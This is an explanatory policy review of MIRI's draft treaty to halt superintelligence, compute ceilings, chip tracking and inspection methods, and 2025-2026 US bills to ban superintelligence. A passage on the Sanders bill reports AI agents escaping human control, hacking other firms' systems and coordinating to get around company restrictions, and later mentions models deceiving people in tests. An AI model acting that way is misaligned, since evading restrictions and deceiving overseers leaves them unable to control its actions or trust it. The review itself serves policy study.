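Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for making an exception. If efficiency keeps rising threefold a year, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, and another such invention could weaken the agreement with almost no warning. Finally, a very different approach to AI might need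 far less computation than current methods.

Scher and colleagues cite several precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens discovered it. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed to avoid certain dangerous genetic experiments. After the Cold War, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and Scher and colleagues think AI researchers who lose their jobs could get similar help.

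The nuclear precedent is legally weakened because the Supreme Court never decided whether the nuclear secrecy rule violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case. AI research is also much more widespread than bomb design was in 1946, and people use its results every day.

The number of people the restrictions would affect depends on the field. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. The main chip companies employ around a million people. Only a few thousand of them may be crucial researchers, and supervising the companies might be easier than supervising the individuals. The ban on better AI chips would stop Nvidia from designing faster ones, a large part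 of its business.

The hardest part is deciding what "would materially advance toward" superintelligence. The September treaty restricts every gain in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods, which is easier to apply but also covers much harmless work. The November wording is narrower and leaves far more to officials' judgment. One reader described it as a committee that decides what counts as research on human-level AI and then bans it. The team replied that it did not yet have good answers on the details of Article VIII.

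### Countries that do not join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to deal with countries that refuse to sign.

Its main instrument is the supply of chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. They would also need permission to sell non-members any other chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which includes the processors in practically every current phone and laptop. Countries that joined could buy and use AI chips under supervision, and Scher and colleagues hope that most would prefer this. Chips wear out, so a non-member would gradually lose the computing power it had.

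If a country or company still tried to build superintelligence, Article XII would allow members to take "Protective Actions". Except in an emergency, they must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. A country that does so must publicly state its targets and what would make it stop. It must also limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

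Yudkowsky proposed much the same threat in 2023, without these limits. Scher and colleagues think stating the threat openly makes it more credible and harder to abuse. They mention the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

The agreement bases the right to attack on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and most governments would not consider a training run to be one. A country outside the agreement also hasn't agreed to be bombed. Members can act without the council's approval, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. Because it decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a ruling against itself.

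Under the text, a member could take the same action against another member. But neither China nor the United States seems at all likely to accept the other's strike on one of its data centres as a legitimate protective measure just because it had signed Article XII. Between these two main powers, the agreement would work only if both preferred the halt to a race.

### Changing the limits and leaving

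Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to see whether the limits are still low enough. If it finds an urgent danger, its director can change the FLOP limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Miotti's treaty has yearly meetings and no voting rule, so its members could not react nearly as fast. For larger changes, the council can amend the agreement by consensus, and all members meet every three years to review it.

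A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if, as in Miotti's treaty, extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it must remove all its registered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. After leaving, it remains subject to Protective Actions.

These terms would stop a country from leaving and exceeding the ceiling within days, as it could under Miotti's treaty. But the United States would probably refuse, because it would have to destroy or give away data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars just when its government had concluded that the agreement threatened its vital interests. Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let China and the United States permanently disable each other's clusters, or moving important data centres to third countries. They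 left these out of the draft to keep the means of deterrence to a minimum.

A commenter asked why any superpower would sign an agreement that shifted so much power away from it. MIRI replied that it had little confidence in the exact withdrawal terms, but that it assumed leaders who already fear superintelligence and so would not find leaving attractive. That is a reasonable answer for the governments that sign, but a later government might not share their fear.

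### Does the halt have an end?

Much of the debate after publication was between people who all wanted a slowdown. Some of MIRI's critics objected that it had no exit plan, and preferred to keep developing more capable AI slowly and under supervision. The AI Futures Project made a similar proposal in 2026, which would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. Defenders of the agreement add that the council could relax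 the limits given convincing evidence of safety, and that people in 2025 could not sensibly specify that evidence. Critics replied that once the council began approving larger models, it would be following the critics' own plan anyway.

The agreement provides for lifting the ceiling but includes no test for deciding when to do so. The United States and China would both have to agree that the evidence was good enough, so either could keep the ceiling in place indefinitely. People who think lifting it too early would be fatal will see this as an advantage, but those who expect AI to cure diseases will see each year of deadlock as causing deaths that AI could have prevented.

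Critics also disagreed about how long the halt should last. One accepted that the world *might* need decades, but not that it certainly does, and thought MIRI's text blurred the two claims. Scher and colleagues say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last for decades because they think alignment is difficult and cannot tell how difficult. They note that leaders could end it early.

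The critics mainly worried that the agreement would collapse before researchers had finished their safety work. In simulation games they had played, such agreements often broke down. If collapse is likely, it matters how much safety research people complete first, and the critics think more capable models would speed up that research, both as assistants and as objects of study. A ban on much AI research would then waste some of the time the agreement gained.

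Scher and colleagues answer that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the alignment problems of superintelligence, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to use. Safety researchers could still apply for an exception, so the agreement would allow some of the experiments the critics want. The dispute is over whether AI systems can be capable enough to do the difficult research while people can still control them, and neither side has settled this by experiment.

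The research restrictions would reduce the overhang, an advantage that the critics did not discuss. Under MIRI's agreement, methods and chip designs would improve far more slowly and the council could limit chip production, so if the agreement collapsed after ten years, the jump that followed would be smaller.

### Surveillance and the concentration of power

In July 2025, before either draft appeared, *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* criticized an earlier paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis on the technical requirements for a halt. It called their plan an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" because it relied on tracking chips, building surveillance and off switches into hardware, and concentrating computers in central facilities. It warned that officials might abuse these powers and that the plan could do more harm than the danger it was meant to prevent. The November agreement contains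 most of the same measures and adds monitoring of researchers.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse these powers. They argue that the current course is more dangerous, because a company that built a superintelligence and could control it might give one to ten people unrivalled military and economic power. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and classify some research. To guard against abuse, they suggest narrowly defined powers, transparency and control by several countries.

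The comparison with a handful of all-powerful executives holds only if somebody could control the superintelligence, which MIRI thinks is very unlikely with present methods. The argument should therefore persuade people who are more optimistic about alignment than MIRI. People who share MIRI's pessimism hardly need the argument, because for them the danger of extinction already outweighs the danger of surveillance.

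The safeguards are weak. A researcher can ask officials to reconsider whether a topic should be restricted, but the agreement provides no independent court, and only governments can start the formal dispute procedure. Whistleblowers have better protection, including a right to asylum for themselves and their families. The September treaty let the agency monitor the "whereabouts" of researchers as well as their employment. The November version keeps only employment, which is an improvement, though a government that already spies on its citizens could still track researchers without the treaty.

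### Political will and the work of 2026

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. They also say the agreement would prevent people from building some useful AI, sacrifice America's technological lead, cause losses for industry and investors, and create some risk that inspections would expose secrets.

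MIRI therefore suggests starting with smaller steps. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, and would begin tracking chips within their own borders. They would then exchange information about data centres and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate the ceiling only after that, while testing verification methods together. Each early step would be useful even if the next never came. But MIRI also argues that waiting makes the final agreement harder to enforce, so a slow approach might undermine its own goal.

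MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement replied that states often lack the will for a policy until they suddenly have it, for instance after a crisis or a surge of public support. In July the full agreement appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference, and Scher and colleagues still acknowledged in the abstract that political will was missing. In August MIRI's team published a framework for predicting which alarming events would lead to an effective response.

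Most of the other 2026 work listed on the team's blog concerns verification. In April the team asked whether a country could secretly spread a training run over many small sites during a pause. Later projects examined how to limit the connections between chips so that the chips can run models but not train them, and how to monitor a data centre without exposing private information. An August study looked at what longer computation at run time means for training thresholds. The blog lists no post on where to draw the line between permitted and banned research, the question the team left open in Article VIII.

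## How a ceiling would be enforced

To enforce a ceiling, inspectors have to know where the AI chips are and what they are computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides the work into following new chips from the factory to a supervised site, finding the chips that people already own, and making sure that nobody uses supervised chips for a forbidden run. Most of the proposed measures concern the supervised chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because inspectors will have to find smaller buildings as dangerous runs come to need fewer chips.

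### How many chips a forbidden run needs

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The time one chip needs for a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's agreement, is therefore

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds

or about 79 years. That is roughly 29,000 chip-days, a chip-day being one chip working for one day. A thousand chips sharing the work need 29 days, if we ignore the efficiency they lose by having to exchange data. The table gives the times for three proposed ceilings: MIRI's 10^24, the 10^25 in the "Compute Pause Button" paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Aguirre's 10^27. (Koopmanschap and Barten also find an absolute limit of 10^27 in the full text of *A Narrow Path*, although ControlAI's briefs for lawmakers leave it out.)

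| H100s at 40% of peak | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

The first column shows why MIRI's registration limit is as low as 16 H100s, since an unregistered cluster of 1,000 could reach 10^24 FLOP between two monthly inspections. (MIRI's own figure for 16 chips is two years instead of five, because it assumes faster arithmetic and better use of the chips.)

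A higher ceiling is much easier to enforce. Even 10,000 unregistered H100s would take eight years to reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP, so governments could leave universities and small companies alone and concentrate on a few hundred large sites. However, developers could lawfully train far more capable models.

Newer chips shorten all these times. The generation after the H100 peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so 16 of the newer chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years instead of five. MIRI allows for this by stating its limit in H100 equivalents, so six of the newer chips use up nearly the whole allowance. If the treaty counted chips instead of computing capacity, its limit would have been out of date within one product generation. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single cabinet of 72 newer chips, is far above the limit and could perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over five months.

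### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to control. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow them from the factories that make the processors and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to installation at a declared site. AI chips depend on TSMC and ASML, and also on high-bandwidth memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. No other company can match TSMC in the packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. Under MIRI's agreement, a factory that inspectors could not supervise would not be allowed to make AI chips. This rule matters most for China, which would have to let inspectors into its own growing chip industry.

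Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the records needed to enforce a ceiling. Each chip would get a cryptographic identity at the factory, and an international registry would record its owner, location and declared purpose. Customs officers could then check shipments against the registry and seize unregistered chips. Cloud companies would check the identity of anyone renting large amounts of computation. Governments could also set yearly quotas for chip production, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled medicines.

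Tracking AI chips requires no new technology, but it is difficult because manufacturers make millions of them a year and they are small and easy to carry. Scher and colleagues propose that each member state give 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer and update its register of clusters every 90 days. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction. These records would show who has a chip and where it should be, but not what it is computing.

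### Export controls already in force

The United States already has part of the system needed to enforce a ceiling. It has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still use American chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued a rule meant to close this gap, and it took effect on 19 November 2026 (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

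Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, explains the rule. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing capacity to companies that are based, or whose parent is based, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. An H100 counts for 15,840 units, so about 758 of them would reach the threshold. At 40 per cent of peak, that many chips would reach MIRI's ceiling in 38 days and Aguirre's in a little over a century.

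Several features of the rule would be useful in a treaty:

- It measures computing capacity, whatever the model of chip.
- It counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one.
- It covers later changes of use, so an owner who starts serving Chinese companies after buying the chips may need a licence as well.
- It applies to American-controlled chips anywhere in the world.

The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government fears buyers there may pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet certain conditions. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the line have 90 days to obtain a licence.

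However, the rule does not limit how large a model anyone may train. It also depends on what the exporter knows about its customers, which is weaker evidence than an inspector's measurements. American chip policy has also changed direction often. The government issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce the system, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, including a control on exporting the weights of trained models. A foreign government that relied on American controls would want a commitment that the next administration could not drop so easily.

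### Finding the chips already sold

Tracking chips at the factory would miss those that people already own. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Chinese owners have about 1.1 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners have about 3.4 million. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

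An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI has located sites that hold 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites and used only public sources. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and those chips may have no reliable sales record.

A government has strong powers to search its own territory. It can already order owners to report their chips, demand sales records from Nvidia and from server makers such as Dell, and question the technicians who build data centres. It can also buy chips from their owners or offer cheap electricity at supervised sites. In MIRI's timetable, governments would supervise every cluster above 10,000 H100 equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, and those above 100 by the hundredth. Most chips are in a few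 very large data centres, so governments would control most of the computing power long before they had found most of the owners.

The timetable looks optimistic because it assumes that intelligence services and domestic authorities have already prepared and that most owners cooperate. It also gives a rival less reassurance, because a government that wants to keep some chips secret will not look for them very hard.

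Scher and colleagues argue that hidden chips are worth searching for even though new chips will soon make up most of the world's computing power, because the danger depends on the number of unsupervised chips, whatever their share of the total. A hidden cluster would shrink over time, since AI chips typically last only a few years and it could not easily replace them. But if training methods improve threefold a year, the hidden stock would have to shrink by two-thirds every year to keep the danger from growing.

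### Checking a declared site

Once the chips are in declared sites, inspectors have to check how their owners use them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, draws on interviews with 18 experts to describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. If a government defeated one method, the others could still expose its violations.

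The table lists the main technical methods. Most of the development times come from Al Ramiah and colleagues, who took them from papers published in 2024.

| Method | What it can show or prevent | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Which chips are present, how they are connected and whether they are on | Available now |
| Power and heat sensors | How much work the chips are doing | Needs development |
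| Network taps | Whether the chips ran only the declared program | Needs development; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Recomputing samples | Whether a training run happened as declared | Needs secure computers that both sides trust |
| Limits on connections between chips | Prevents many chips from training one model together | Less than 1 year |
| Licences in the chip's firmware | Stops a chip after an approved amount of computation | Within 1 year, but open to tampering |
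| Sealed supervising processors | How much computation went into a model | Several years |
| Model locking | Prevents a trained model from running on unapproved chips | 1 to 5 years |

Permanent monitoring is normal in other industries. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment worldwide. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Scher and colleagues would start the same way, by giving inspectors continuous access to the chips. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, its chips would have to stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power as the one measure that works even if all the more sophisticated ones fail, although it would also prevent owners from using their chips lawfully.

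Inspectors could recompute parts of the declared work while the chips keep running. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector can pick one, rerun the next stretch of training on a trusted computer, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the developer had falsified one stretch in ten, checking 30 stretches at random would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of catching at least one. For a run with 10,000 stretches, this would take only 0.3 per cent of the original computation. The test needs saved copies that the developer cannot rewrite afterwards. It also needs methods for recognising data or code made to fool it, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

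Recomputation confirms only the work that a developer declares. To catch undeclared work, inspectors would estimate the chips' total computation from power use and other measurements, then subtract the declared work. A low ceiling requires far more precise instruments, as well as more inspectors. For example, 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month. If inspectors could account for this total only to within 5 per cent, the unexplained part would add up to 10^24 FLOP in two months, but would take about 160 years to reach 10^27.

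Devices built into the chips could eventually give the most precise figures. The simplest version is a licence like the one Aguirre proposes, which the owner must renew once the chip has used up its allowance of computation. This works without an internet connection. Intel already sells processor features that customers unlock later in a similar way. Owners could install the licensing software on existing chips, but a well-funded owner might be able to alter it or forge a licence.

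A more secure design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), seals each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that supervises it. The processor attaches a receipt to every intermediate result that records how much computation produced it. An inspector could follow the receipts back to the start of training and add up all the FLOP that went into the finished model, as Aguirre's strict counting rule requires. Limiting each chip alone would not be enough, because thousands of chips can contribute to the same model.

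Scher and colleagues expect secure devices of this kind to take two to five years to develop. They think owners could then retrofit existing chips in one or two years, and they cite an estimate of four years for new chips to come into use, which makes the total three to nine years. China and the United States would also each worry that the other's designers had hidden something in the chips. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend open designs that both sides can examine, but nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm on a large scale that a finished chip matches its published design.

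### Training, ordinary use and military secrets

Under most of the proposals, companies could keep running existing models for their customers, so inspectors would have to distinguish this work from training. The most useful clue is how much data the chips exchange. When thousands of chips train one model, they must constantly share their results, whereas a few chips can answer a customer's question on their own. A data centre with slow connections between groups of chips could still serve customers but would be poor at training.

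The difference between training a model and running it for customers is shrinking. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work from early 2025 in which Google DeepMind trained models with about a hundredth of the usual communication and achieved comparable results. They conclude that governments should restrict connections only alongside methods that count total computation. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from customer use, because the model spends much of its training answering questions, as it does for customers.

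As methods for training over slow connections improve, it also becomes harder to decide which sites inspectors can ignore. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers exempting data centres that are too small for a large training run, but warns that many small sites together might manage one. MIRI's agreement addresses this by restricting research on these training methods and by counting connected chips as one cluster. The American rule on remote access also counts linked data centres together, so regulators already accept the principle. Enforcing such a rule would be much harder than writing it, because inspectors would have to prove that separate sites worked on the same model.

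Military data centres would be hard to inspect even if their owners obeyed the rules. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use large computers for purposes unrelated to AI, and they will not want foreign inspectors to see them. The countries with the most such sites would also be the ones whose compliance mattered most. Scher and colleagues would allow more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at these sites, though they admit that other countries may find this unfair.

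Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the data on site, using computers that both sides have checked, so that inspectors learn only whether the work was allowed. This could protect military secrets and the companies' models, but the secure computers it requires do not yet exist at the necessary scale. Until they do, governments will have to choose between letting inspectors see more than they would like and switching the chips off, and a military that depends on those chips would resist both.

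### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that is unusually large for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every smaller one. This is a single study based on public images, and intelligence services may do better.

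Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many of them. By one estimate, between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Electricity records help identify very large consumers, but factories and bitcoin miners also use a lot of power day and night.

Satellites are therefore far more useful for enforcing a high ceiling than a low one. A site with slightly fewer than 10,000 H100s, just small enough to escape notice, would need more than eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP but only about three days to reach 10^24. These figures assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government does try, Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A hidden site with 100,000 would reach even Aguirre's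 ceiling in less than ten months.

For smaller sites, governments would have to depend mostly on people who know about them. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but say that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person at a hidden site had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87 per cent with 200 staff but only about 10 per cent with ten. A government hiding a site would also choose loyal staff, so the true chances might be lower. Interviews with engineers and suppliers have the same weakness, though people who lie in them have to keep their stories consistent with one another.

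A good lead can trigger a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. MIRI borrows this from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Once the United States and China both approve the visit, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The agreement allows at most 20 such inspections per country each year, so inspectors need good intelligence to choose among thousands of possible buildings.

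Nuclear inspection is only a partly encouraging precedent, because an AI training run leaves no physical residue in the building. IAEA inspectors uncovered secret Iranian enrichment sites in the early 2000s, and they can detect traces of nuclear material long after work has stopped. After a training run, if the owner has removed the chips and records, an inspector may find only an empty room with a large electricity connection.

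### Penalties

The mildest penalties affect only the site or company concerned. An authority could refuse to renew a chip's licence, order the owner to switch the chips off, or demand closer monitoring. Once secure devices existed, the chips could stop automatically when a run reached its limit. Baker and colleagues are wary of tools that can both inspect and disable chips, because whoever controls such a tool could misuse it. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

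Regulators could also fine companies and revoke their licences to make, export or rent out chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. A frontier AI company might treat a fine of that size as a cost of doing business, but losing its chip supply could leave it unable to compete.

The main penalty against a country is also the loss of supply. Other states could stop selling it AI chips, chipmaking machines, spare parts and design software. This would hurt a country without its own chip industry within a few years, as its chips wore out, but it would do little to stop a training run already under way. Under MIRI's agreement, the council could also make a member give up AI hardware, call for economic sanctions or, as a last resort, recommend the sabotage and military strikes allowed by Article XII. Better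 inspection cannot settle the political question of whether the United States and China would accept such penalties against themselves.

Governments could penalize a country for keeping inspectors out, even without proof that it had carried out a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as governments can in nuclear non-proliferation. This would remove much of the advantage of hiding evidence.

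Enforcers would struggle to stop a violation in time. Under MIRI's dispute procedure, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A site with 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days. Inspectors already in the building could cut the power in time, but sanctions would come too late. An air strike might also come too late, since it would destroy the chips but not any copies of the finished model stored elsewhere.

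## From compute ceilings to bills that ban superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

Most voters can't tell from a FLOP ceiling what it is supposed to prevent. From October 2025, prominent campaigns asked governments to prohibit superintelligence itself, regardless of training compute. By September 2026, there were bills to do this in the United States and Britain.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

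The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. In a short preamble, the institute describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially every cognitive task.

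The early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. More than 100,000 people have signed since, over three times as many as signed the pause letter. Some of them would probably not have signed a text that named a FLOP figure or an inspection agency.

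Unlike the pause letter, which called for a six-month pause, the statement has no time limit. Its second condition requires public support even if scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. A few prominent dissenters might be enough grounds to deny that a consensus exists, and "strong public support" could mean support in a poll, a parliamentary vote or a referendum.

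The statement's prohibition also covers only superintelligence, so frontier companies could keep training larger models until the next one would be superintelligent, provided they could tell when they had reached that point. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would require them to stop well before their models became dangerous.

### From campaigners to legislators

ControlAI had been taking a similar message to British politicians since 2024. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its campaign, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The text they supported described superintelligent AI as a danger to national and global security but called only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. ControlAI has also lobbied lawmakers in Canada and the United States.

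Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, led with a global compute cap in 2023, although his draft treaty also banned superintelligence at any size. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) put the ban first and urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot", meaning an accident serious enough to alarm people but not to destroy them. The article appeared in TIME on 23 September, the day a bill to ban superintelligence reached the US Congress.

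In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and sets fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that do not comply. The bill counts both integer and floating-point operations, so developers could not avoid the threshold by switching number formats. The threshold determines which systems the government tests, but the bill does not limit their size.

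On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). This would slow the growth of computing power, but companies could still train larger models in their existing data centres. It would also affect data centres that had nothing to do with frontier AI.

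On 3 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a ban on superintelligence itself. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Two other House members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act the same day. Common Dreams contrasted it with the Sanders plan because the act's guidelines for companies that deploy AI agents would be voluntary.

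The sponsors pointed to recent accidents. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. In one incident, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders's office also quoted earlier promises by all three companies to stop or pause if they could not make their models safe, and argued that none had taken meaningful steps to keep them.

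### What the Sanders bill would forbid

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September, would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second test is close to the definition in MIRI's agreement.

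The first test is stricter on developers than the Statement on Superintelligence, since a system could beat people at most tasks long before it beat everyone at nearly all of them. Three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary for the announcement, had an even stricter test, which covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

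That wording might have banned a product already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, or roughly human-level AI, according to Axios. A prosecutor could have quoted him against the company. The later wording gives OpenAI a much better defence.

A court would still have to decide what "most domains or tasks" means. It would have to choose a list of tasks and whom to compare the system with, such as an average adult or the best specialist in each field. If the list counted translation between each pair of a hundred languages as a separate task, it would include 4,950 translation tasks, and an ordinary chatbot would beat almost any person at most of them. The same chatbot might fail on a list based on office work. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*,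 concluded from benchmark results that no model on the market met the definition, but a different list of tasks could change that conclusion.

Ganglani also worries that the second test could cover a narrow program that designs pathogens. That seems unlikely under the wording Stan reports, because one could not plan and carry out an attack by itself. Such a program fits better under another part of the bill, on what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

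This part could affect current models far more than the ban on superintelligence does. Researchers have seen existing models deceive people in tests, and AI companies cannot rule out that their models would help with biological weapons. Roll Call describes the provision as a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch. The difference matters a lot to a company whose programming agent rewrites parts of its own software. The sponsors' summary suggests the milder reading, at least for some abilities, because it describes officials supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities from a system.

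### A temporary compute cap

The bill also contains a compute limit, although the sponsors said little about it in public. It would immediately halt work on "advanced" AI systems, defined as those trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

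During the pause, 10^25 would therefore be a compute cap within the United States. Afterwards it would be a licensing threshold, at the same level as the one for the training licence in *A Narrow Path*. A developer could still train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

Nobody can say how long the pause would last. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a much smaller agency, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and the Senate took another two years to confirm its first permanent director. A slow start for the new department would weaken the cap as training methods improved, even if the law stayed the same. If the department needed three years and methods became three times as efficient each year, a run just below 10^25 FLOP would by then match a run 27 times as large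 at the original efficiency, which is more than half the compute used for Grok 4.

"Fully staffed" is also a poor test for ending a pause. A Senate that wanted to prolong the pause could refuse to confirm officials, and a president who disliked it could quickly appoint people friendly to the industry and have them issue loose rules. The charters would at least reduce the overhang, because the department could approve larger runs gradually.

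### Penalties and reach

The new department would sit in the president's cabinet, advised by a board of experts. Companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Officials would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence they found. That last task is the least convincing part of the plan. The sponsors want the ban because people might be unable to control a superintelligence, and in that case officials might also be unable to destroy it.

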